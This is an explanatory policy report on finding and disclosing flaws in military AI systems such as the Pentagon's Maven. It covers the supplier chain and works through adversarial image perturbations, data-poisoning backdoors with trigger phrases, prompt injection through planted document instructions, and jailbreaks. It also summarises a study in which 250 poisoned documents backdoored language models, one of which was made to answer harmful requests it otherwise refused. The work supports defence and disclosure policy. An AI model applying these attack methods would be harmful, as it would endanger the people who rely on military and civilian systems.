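# Disclosing the flaws of military AI systems: why it is hard, and proposals for sharing what is known

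## Who builds military AI, what can go wrong, and who could be told

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in drone and satellite footage, steer unmanned vehicles, sort intelligence and do a lot of ordinary office work. Much of it comes from private companies. Like other software, it has flaws, and the people who discover a flaw are often not the people who depend on the system. Telling those who depend on it lets them repair the flaw or work around it, but can also help an enemy, a competitor or an opposing lawyer. Computer security specialists have argued over this trade-off for decades. Military AI complicates it with classified networks and a longer chain of companies. The best-documented case is the United States, where the buyer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War.

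### How much of it is in use

The best-known American system is Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) describes its growth into a platform that covers everything from detecting a target to striking it. The data company Palantir supplies the current version, the Maven Smart System. Language models were added later. According to BBC interviews relayed by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, analysts went through satellite and drone images in Maven, and the data then passed to Anthropic's language model Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*,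 2026). A flaw in Maven therefore affects more people than it once did.

In the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American command for the Middle East used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Citing Pentagon data, they put the campaign at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total after one month, so the average was between about 340 and 430 a day. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The former officials whom O'Connor cites say only that such systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, which does not establish how often they were wrong. Even a small error rate would matter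 at this volume. For illustration, if one identification in a hundred were wrong, 130 strikes would have been based on misidentifications.

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy their technology on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret and Level 7 handles highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry count the agreements as growth from one frontier vendor to eight. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and general-purpose models are those that others can build many different products on.

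The count needs two qualifications. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center at New York University, had already listed xAI's Grok beside Claude as certified for classified systems in March. The eight companies also do different jobs. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computing that models run on, while Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

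The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, a spokesperson told MeriTalk in October for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and the designation was still in force in late November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron are now used instead, as Clubic reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

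The political order to remove Claude came in late February but took until the autumn to carry out. The Pentagon had set a deadline at the end of August, yet people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using the model a week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official quoted by Prensa Libre in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, attributed the delay to how deeply the model was integrated into Maven. Given this delay, the Pentagon may not be able to remove a model within a week of an engineer finding a flaw in it.

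The Pentagon is supposed to adopt models much faster than that. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month requirement. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes reliability one of its four pillars but makes no office responsible for it, and that a month leaves little time to identify how a model fails. The deadline may be partly aspirational, since the department missed its own July date for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

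The Pentagon also uses AI for work other than targeting. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, by May, and Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

### What can go wrong

A flaw is any property of an AI system that can make the system fail, whether or not someone provokes the failure. The definition is broad because it has to cover cases that call for quite different responses.

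A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can exploit. For example, a patch of paint on the roof of a missile launcher might make a vision model classify the launcher as a shed, or a language model might follow an instruction that the enemy planted in a captured document. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that using commercial models in military systems gives adversaries more ways to attack them. An adversary can query the public version of a model, extract some of its training data or build a working imitation, all without access to the military version built on it.

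A blind spot is a range of conditions, often unknown to users, in which a system fails without being attacked. Toh and Ayoub give two real examples. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, target recognition tools developed under Maven identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in falling snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. In a 2021 Air Force test, a system detected missile threats correctly only 25 percent of the time, because its footage came from a different angle than its training footage. Both results are old and are weak evidence of today's accuracy, but they show that conditions as ordinary as snow or a different viewing angle can cause a system to fail.

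Blind spots and vulnerabilities overlap, which causes most of the difficulty in deciding whom to tell. A model that misses tanks in snow has a blind spot. Once an enemy commander learns of it, he can move his tanks when it snows, and the same flaw becomes a vulnerability.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, whatever the cause. Language models, for example, invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Another failure mode is labelling a civilian vehicle as military. Snow, deceptive paint or a badly labelled training set could cause this, so an engineer who knows only the failure mode does not yet know what to repair.

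An incident is an event in which a flaw caused harm or unintended behaviour. Toh and Ayoub describe a Navy exercise off California in which drone boats from BlackSea Technologies, running Lattice software from the defence company Anduril, proved hard to coordinate and steer. The Navy halted for a safety stand-down. The problem came from combining two contractors' software, so neither company would necessarily have found it alone. Anduril said it later fixed the problem. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an analyst might strike a wrongly labelled truck off a target list before anyone fires, and there would be no record of the error unless the analyst wrote it down.

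### The supply chain

Four parties are usually involved in training a model and putting it to use in the field. The model developer trains it. The integrator, a contractor, builds it into a military system, sometimes after training it further on military data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of such "military-tuned" frontier models. The procuring department buys the system and decides whether it is fit for use. The operating unit uses it.

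Each party holds different evidence. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output. Field logs record what the system reported in use and what was actually there. Few contracts are public and their terms differ, so the table is a rough guide to what each party usually holds.

| | Weights | Training data | Test results | Field logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes | Its own, but not what others add later | Its own | No, once the model runs on a classified network |
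| Integrator | For open models, otherwise by contract | The military data it adds | Its tests of the assembled product | What the contract and security clearances allow |
| Procuring department | For open models, otherwise by contract | Its own military data | Its own, and whatever suppliers hand over | Yes, if units keep them and pass them on |
| Operating unit | No | No | Perhaps a summary | Yes, its own |

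The developer's lack of information about its deployed system is the best documented of these gaps, because it became an issue in a lawsuit. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its technology after the Pentagon deployed it and no "kill switch" for it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026), and that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, according to Newsday (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government later abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. The judges who ruled for the government relied instead on the company's role in training and on the updates it could in theory supply, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer set out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). After an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 123 children by Bloomberg's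 count, the head of Anthropic said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part, Clubic reported. Some information does reach the developer. The judges also cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused, and Anthropic had since resolved those problems, so somebody had presumably told the company about them.

An integrator's staff can inspect and modify an open model such as Nemotron, as TechSpot notes, but they can only test a closed model from the outside. Even an open model may come without its training data, which Khlaaf and colleagues stress shapes how a model behaves, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the data private.

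The department should have the widest view, since it can test systems before deployment and has authority over the units. Toh and Ayoub doubt that it uses this position well. They argue that the military may be unable to test or secure a system properly when vendors keep ownership of key parts. They cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to the technology industry, which found that contractors left even basic details of their algorithms off its assessment forms and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons. In September 2025 an Army memo listed "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others, including the Army's inability to control what users saw or did. The Army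 says it dealt with the deficiencies immediately. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter oversight, so readers may discount its conclusions, but the review and the memo came from the military itself.

Operators see the system's output and sometimes what was actually on the ground. They rarely learn why the system produced that output, and they may not learn that it was wrong if nobody inspects what they hit.

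### An invented example

Company A trains a vision model that sorts vehicles by type. Company B builds the model into a targeting aid that marks vehicles on drone video and suggests which are military. An army unit uses the aid in a region with hard winters. While working on the next version of the model, an engineer at Company A runs the current one on winter photographs and notices that it mistakes snow-covered civilian heating-oil trucks for military fuel trucks.

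The engineer and the unit may each lack information that the other has. The engineer can search A's training data and may find that it contains hardly any tankers under snow. She does not know whether B trained the model further and fixed the fault by accident, whether B still ships this version, or whether the unit has ever fired on a heating-oil truck. The unit may have had several odd identifications in January and blamed the weather.

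### Who could be told

Sharing means telling a closed group whose members the teller can identify and usually bind to secrecy, while disclosure means telling the public. People often say "disclosure" for both, which confuses the debate, because a general who opposes publishing the snow problem may be happy for every unit with the targeting aid to know about it.

The smallest group that could be told about a flaw is the system's operators. They cannot repair the model, but the engineer need only tell them not to trust its vehicle labels in snow. Such a limit on use is a mitigation, which reduces the harm from a flaw without removing the flaw. The warning would help somewhat even where a human approves every target, because people under pressure tend to defer to automated output (automation bias).

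The next party to tell is the supplier, which here means both B and A's own management, since management may not yet know what one engineer knows. B can test the whole product in winter conditions. A can try to retrain the model, though learned models are hard to repair in ways that ordinary software is not.

Other suppliers may have the same problem without knowing it. Developers use overlapping collections of public images, so a competitor's model could fail on the same trucks. A flaw that appears in several models, often from different developers, is a transferable flaw. The Pentagon would not fix the problem by replacing A's model with a competitor's that has the same flaw.

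The engineer could then tell other agencies, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over the main responsibility for Maven's work with imagery and maps in 2023. But the engineer would struggle to identify them all. Toh and Ayoub note that the military's inventories of AI systems are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023. A developer whose model reaches the government through several integrators may not know all its final users.

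Allies also have a direct interest in knowing about flaws in American systems. Some use Maven to exchange intelligence with the United States, according to TVN24, so if an American system mislabels a truck, an ally can see the wrong label. The ally might not receive a warning about the error.

Congress can demand answers and change the rules, if it knows what to ask. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report to Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2024 rules on national security AI, which Toh and Ayoub reviewed in March, required agencies to list their high-impact uses but not to give Congress the list. In July, the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office addressed what the department tells Congress and the public about its use of the new AI tools. Giving a committee information in a closed briefing counts as sharing, while giving it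 at an open hearing counts as disclosure.

These circles are not neatly nested, and an ally might well hear of a flaw before Congress does. The public, by contrast, contains everyone, including outside researchers who might find a fix, journalists, people who drive heating-oil trucks, A's competitors, and the enemy. It also knows very little to begin with. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that its publisher, *The Intercept*, had to sue to obtain.

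## Why flaws in learned models are hard to describe, repair and report

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually point to the lines of code that cause it. The engineer who noticed the mislabelled heating-oil trucks cannot do this, because the model's habit of labelling snow-covered tankers as military vehicles comes from a huge number of weights that training adjusted together. Most of those weights also help the model identify other vehicles correctly. She can show colleagues the photographs that the model gets wrong, but she cannot easily tell them which other images it would get wrong, how to fix the flaw or whether a competitor's model has it too.

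### Four kinds of flaw

An adversary can change a vision model's answer with patterns that look like meaningless noise to a person. A model could mistake a bus full of passengers for a tank if the bus had the right pattern on its side, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue*, which describes research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

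Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The adversary plants examples in the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to install a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally except when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that sets off the planted behaviour.

A language model receives its operator's request and the documents it has to summarise as one stream of text, so it may follow hostile instructions hidden in a document. Ordinary programs mostly keep commands and data apart, and a programmer who finds a place where they mix can separate them. Language models have no comparably firm boundary. Training and filters make the problem rarer, but neither guarantees that the next hidden instruction will fail. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists malicious prompts, altered inputs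 and poisoned data as methods of attack that did not exist for older combinations of software and machinery.

Even without an adversary, models often have blind spots in conditions that their training data did not contain. The Maven tools that lost half their accuracy in snow still recognised some tanks, so Khlaaf and colleagues go a bit too far when they write that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". But an operator who sees a vehicle label on his screen may have no way of knowing that the model is working in conditions it was not trained on.

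It can be unclear whether a failure is a flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, gives the example of sunglasses that defeat facial recognition, which people may wear to hide or because it is sunny. Armies have the same difficulty with a white net over a truck. A model that misses a well-camouflaged truck may be doing as well as anyone could expect. Somebody has to decide how well the model should have done before its failure counts as a defect.

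### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest model that shows why invisible changes to an image can matter. Suppose one sorts small black-and-white images of vehicles into military and civilian. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight, adds up the results and gives the label "military" if the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

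An adversary who knows the weights wants to lower the score, but to stay unnoticed he can change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. His best move is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then lowers the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight. Nothing cancels out, so the total drop is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (average size of a weight)

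The drop grows with the number of pixels. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has an n of 40,000. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.01, a change in brightness that hardly anyone would notice. Each pixel then lowers the score by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by 20. A truck that scored 5 before the change now scores −15, and the classifier labels it civilian.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.0005 × √40,000, which is 0.1. The deliberate change moves the score 200 times as far. A tester could therefore add camera noise to thousands of images, see no failures and miss the flaw.

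The flaw is hard to repair because no single weight is wrong. Halving all the weights cuts the adversary's effect from 20 to 10, but it also cuts the truck's score from 5 to 2.5, so the effect is still four times the score. Developers can train a model on altered images to make it more resistant to them, but Musser and colleagues warn that retraining for security can be expensive and can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

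Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over small changes to their input, so their errors can build up in much the same way. An attack is harder in the field than in this calculation. The adversary may not know the weights and usually cannot change single pixels in a drone's camera image. He has to paint or cover the object itself, and the pattern may not work at other distances or in bad light.

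### What a clean test record proves

The obvious response to doubts about a model is to test it. Suppose it gets all of n test images right. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can reasonably rule out any failure rate that would make this chance very small, say below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, after n tests without a failure.

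So 300 perfect tests cannot rule out a failure rate of one percent, the rate assumed in the earlier illustration about the Iran strikes. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 images without a mistake. The images must also be independent. If 300 video frames come from ten flights, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, which would put the bound at about 30 percent.

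The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose all 300 images show summer scenes and a fifth of the unit's missions take place in snow. The test results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 percent in summer, but they put no limit on the rate in snow. Over the whole year the rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8 percent. Even a million more summer images would lower that maximum only to about 20 percent.

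An adversary makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions the model faces. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on using civilian research in defence, states that validation under normal conditions "provides no evidence" of how a model behaves once an adversary is present. Backdoors are the extreme case, because a poisoned model can pass any number of tests if the trigger never appears in the test images.

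The statistics also make a flaw harder to report. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that an issue in a learned model, unlike an ordinary bug, has to meet thresholds of statistical validity. A programmer can prove that a bug exists by making the program crash on demand, but one mislabelled truck shows only that the model is imperfect, which was already known. If the engineer finds three errors among ten photographs of tankers in snow, the true error rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), and an army would probably react very differently to a rate of 7 percent than to one of 65 percent. She needs more such photographs to narrow the range, but a lack of them may well have caused the flaw.

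### How few documents can poison a model

Backdoors are a more serious threat if an adversary can plant one without controlling a large share of the training data. Earlier research assumed that an adversary needed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 percent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption.

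The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights), and generally gave the larger models more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. They picked this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

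The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), or 0.00016 percent of the training text. Under the old assumption that an attack needed 0.1 percent of the data, it would have taken 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In one experiment, the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result is arguably more worrying for the military, because its integrators fine-tune commercial models on additional data. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning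 data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though they add that researchers have done less work on how practical this route is.

The study undermines the idea that a larger training set dilutes the effect of poisoned documents, but it does not show that 250 of them would compromise the models inside Maven. Gibberish is easy to notice, and subtler behaviour, such as overlooking one type of vehicle, might take more poisoned documents. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives realistic safety training afterwards.

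### Four differences from ordinary bugs

*Securing AI*, a 2022 report by Lohn and Hoffman for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four ways in which the vulnerabilities of learned models tend to differ from those of ordinary software. Newer evidence supports some of these differences better than others.

**Patches are often incomplete.** According to CSET, a patch for a learned model often fixes only part of the vulnerability and can be expensive or reduce performance. In one experiment in the poisoning study, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then kept training it on clean data to see whether the backdoor would fade. It did, but slowly and unevenly. Three versions of the attack, which differed only in how the researchers mixed in the poisoned data, all worked almost perfectly at the start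 and then weakened at different speeds. One weakened faster than another early on but was stronger by the end. A developer who tried this repair would have trouble knowing when to stop. Some faults are easier to fix, such as the refusals that Anthropic resolved.

**Many systems are inherently vulnerable.** CSET compares them to old Windows XP computers, which stay in use although their supplier no longer repairs them. The poisoning results fit this view, because developers collect ever more text from the web while the work needed to poison it stays about the same. But a system can be hard to attack even if its model is vulnerable. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's programme for attacking military AI in realistic tests, warned in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had focused too much on the model and that an enemy could also attack the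 sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. This is also mildly good news, because engineers can encrypt a data link or add a second sensor to check the first, even if they cannot repair the model.

**A flaw may be specific to one user's version.** Musser and colleagues agree with CSET that attacks and mitigations may not carry over between locally tuned versions of a model, and that a flaw may disappear with the next update if a company retrains constantly. By contrast, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap—the Growing Disconnect Between Established Vulnerability Disclosure and AI Security* that weaknesses in AI are generally independent of the model. The poisoning study gives their view some support, since its methods worked on the team's own models and on existing ones from three other developers.

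The two claims are compatible because a technique, such as poisoning or painting patterns on vehicles, works on many models, while a particular trigger or pattern may work on only one. So a warning about the technique is useful to almost everyone, but a report of a particular pattern should include the model's version number.

**Laboratory results may not hold in the field.** CSET found that attacks on learned models often failed outside the laboratory and were more useful as warnings than as weapons. DARPA similarly noted in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model, so the results might not carry over to real operations. For this reason, according to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

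DARPA set up Bastian's programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), to find out. Its teams attack unmanned ground vehicles, and later drones, in field exercises that last at least a week. Their inside knowledge ranges from full access to the model to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

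No SABER results appear to be public. Secrecy is one likely reason, since DARPA runs the programme at the Secret level and has to approve any publication. The work is also recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and the software company Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year contract in May. Kitware says many AI-enabled platforms remain vulnerable, but it gives no figures and is paid to look for vulnerabilities. For now, nobody outside the programme can tell whether CSET's fourth difference holds on a battlefield. Even published results would not show whether it holds for language models, because DARPA left them out of scope.

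Although demonstrations can be brittle, CSET recommended that people who report flaws supply more of them, because the owner of a tuned model often cannot tell whether a flaw affects his version until he tries the attack on it. Demonstrations may be hard to supply, however. Bieringer and colleagues observe that owners usually keep both models and data confidential, so an outsider struggles to share or reproduce an AI vulnerability without revealing either. Military images that prove a flaw may also be classified.

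### How flaws pass from one model to another

Two models may share a flaw because their training data overlap or because one was built from the other. An integrator that tunes a commercial model starts from the developer's weights, and tuning may not change how the model handles cases that the new data do not cover. If Company B tunes A's vehicle model on desert footage, the model learns nothing new about snow, and the military product inherits any flaw A's model had with snow.

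Backdoors may also pass from a model to versions trained further from it, but the evidence is limited. Souly and colleagues cite one earlier study in which backdoors triggering gibberish output survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another study found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during the main training.

Because a model's flaws can pass to systems built from it, a civilian can expose a military weakness without knowing it. Suppose a motorway operator uses A's model to count traffic and complains on a public forum that the software reports army fuel convoys every time it snows. The operator does not know that a targeting aid was built from the same model. A foreign intelligence officer who reads the complaint needs two more facts to infer that the aid has the same fault: that it uses A's model, and that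 B's tuning did not fix the fault. The first may be public knowledge, since the War Department has announced some of its suppliers. He can only guess at the second, but he loses little by being wrong if he just uses the guess to decide when to move his fuel trucks.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI may need to be insulated entirely from commercial models. This would stop military models from inheriting flaws from commercial ones, but a separately trained military model could still have the same gaps if its developer used similar data. It would also go against the Pentagon's rule to adopt frontier models within 30 days.

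Flaws can also spread from military to civilian products. RACER, a DARPA programme that was ending in early 2026, developed software that drives vehicles off-road without GPS. It can readily be adapted for farming, construction, mining and transport, as Daigle (2026) reported in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, and DARPA has promoted it to private equity investors. A bidder for SABER asked a question that assumed RACER was one of the systems under attack, and DARPA neither confirmed nor denied this in its answer. If the bidder was right, a Secret exercise could reveal a weakness that also affects civilian vehicles such as mining trucks, whose owners would not be cleared to hear about it.

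Enemy systems may have the same flaws, so a team that finds a flaw in its own side's system may also have found a way to attack the enemy's. DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones also fall within SABER's scope.

### Whether to tell anyone about a flaw that nobody can fix

With ordinary software, the case for keeping a flaw secret temporarily depends on the supplier patching it. The finder keeps quiet until the product is repaired, then publishes. If no full repair is coming, there is no obvious time to publish, and people disagree about what to do instead.

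One argument for more secrecy is that an attack nobody can block stays useful for as long as the system is in service, so publishing it would give the enemy a lasting advantage without leading to a repair. Even Bieringer and colleagues, who want much more reporting, accept that immediate sharing can alert more attackers to vulnerable targets. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI could also undermine strategic stability as states come to rely on it for decisions.

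The difficulty of repairing models is also an argument for disclosure. If the supplier cannot repair the model, only the users can reduce the harm, by limiting when they rely on it or by adding a second check, and they will not do either unless they know about the flaw. CSET expects responsibility to shift from vendors to users for this reason and recommends that people who disclose flaws inform users and their security managers as well as vendors. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave systems running with known vulnerabilities, which makes it more important that the people who depend on them know. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, say too many organisations adopting AI are "oblivious" to its vulnerabilities. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls for developers to fix jailbreaks (prompts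 that get round a model's safeguards) urgently, and for policymakers, users and the public to learn that they exist once that is safe.

Souly and colleagues faced this choice with their own work, and they published the finding but withheld the code and data. They argued that publicity helps the defender more, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned data first and the defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. This is persuasive for poisoning but much less so for altered inputs, where the attacker can design his pattern after the army has fielded the model.

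DARPA's earlier programme on deceptive inputs, GARD, released a test platform, a toolbox and a dataset of physical patches to researchers everywhere, as NDTV reported. Its SABER programme is secret. The difference is reasonable enough, since GARD studied defences in general and SABER attacks systems that could be deployed within one to three years. SABER's teams give feedback to the people who run the systems they test, but DARPA is not paying anyone in the programme to improve the defences.

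The disagreement is smaller in the military than it looks, because CSET was writing mainly about users in general, whereas a commander can warn military users privately. Such a warning would still not reach the motorway operator, however, and warnings become harder to keep secret as more people receive them.

How much a warning reveals to an enemy also depends on the flaw. An enemy who intercepts advice to compare the model's labels with a thermal image still does not know which pattern fools the model. A warning that a model may contain a backdoor reveals little to the enemy who planted it, because he already knows it is there. A warning that a model performs poorly in snow reveals more, because an enemy needs no technical skill to act on it.

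## The military case for secrecy and its limits

An army whose targeting aid mistakes snow-covered heating-oil trucks for military fuel trucks has an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. The argument for secrecy makes four claims:

- The enemy would probably not find the flaw without help.
- If he learned of it, he could use it before the army repaired it.
- The people who would be told could do little with the knowledge.
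- Keeping the flaw secret costs less than exposing it.

All four claims are true of some flaws, but people often take them for granted. Some of the evidence for them counts only against telling the public, not against telling the supplier or the units that use the system.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Computer security specialists say that "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. He answered with a model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, that separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

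| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain, such as a fact that everyone can already look up | Open source, such as a bug in code that attackers can read anyway |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military, such as the location of a minefield | Information sharing, such as a warning about an attack that others could copy |

Swire expected disclosure in a military setting to help attackers but not defenders, because an army knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve their defences. He expected disclosure to do more good where a system has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. Military AI fits both descriptions. The army can give orders to its own units, but it cannot reliably reach the motorway operator and other civilian users of Company A's model, and it has no authority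 over them. The snow problem therefore probably belongs under information sharing.

The model also explains why secrecy tends to work better for armies than for software companies. A hidden trap is most effective against the first attack. If attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt, secrecy becomes less effective, as it does for mass-market software. Swire used a separate variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004).

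How much an enemy learns from trying to fool a targeting aid depends on what he can access. If he paints a pattern on a truck and the truck survives, he learns very little, because the model may have missed the truck, an analyst may have overruled the model, or the drone may have been somewhere else. But if he can query the commercial model inside the aid, he learns from every image he tries.

### Whether the enemy would find the flaw anyway

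The advice to assume that the enemy knows your system came from military cryptography. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that an army's cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main defence, because hiding a flaw does not remove it, and somebody else may find it.

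Kerckhoffs's principle, however, is hard to apply to a learned model. A cipher can stay secure after its design is stolen because it depends on a key, which the army can change the same day. A vision model has no key, so if an enemy learns which pattern makes it overlook a launcher, the army has nothing it can replace as quickly. The principle is a good reason to design systems that do not rely on one model, but it gives less guidance about a flawed model already in the field.

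Measurements of rediscovery are more useful here. Rediscovery means independently finding a flaw that someone else already knows about. Governments care about it because they have to decide whether to report software vulnerabilities or keep them for spying. Two studies published in 2017 found quite different rediscovery rates.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, analysed more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that attacks a system through a vulnerability, in this case one that the software's makers had not yet fixed. The data came from a group of vulnerability researchers that the report calls BUSBY. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8 percent of the vulnerabilities in the collection in a typical year, 0.87 percent in a 90-day period, and 40 percent over all 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years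 on average before its vulnerability became public.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked instead at how often different people reported the same flaw to the same software project. They mostly counted flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second independent report | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
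| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures from October 2017. Herr and Schneier had given a rate of 15 to 20 percent within a year in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, that July. They then learned that some of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Even the revised OpenSSL figure is doubtful. Two groups found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous vulnerability, within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one.

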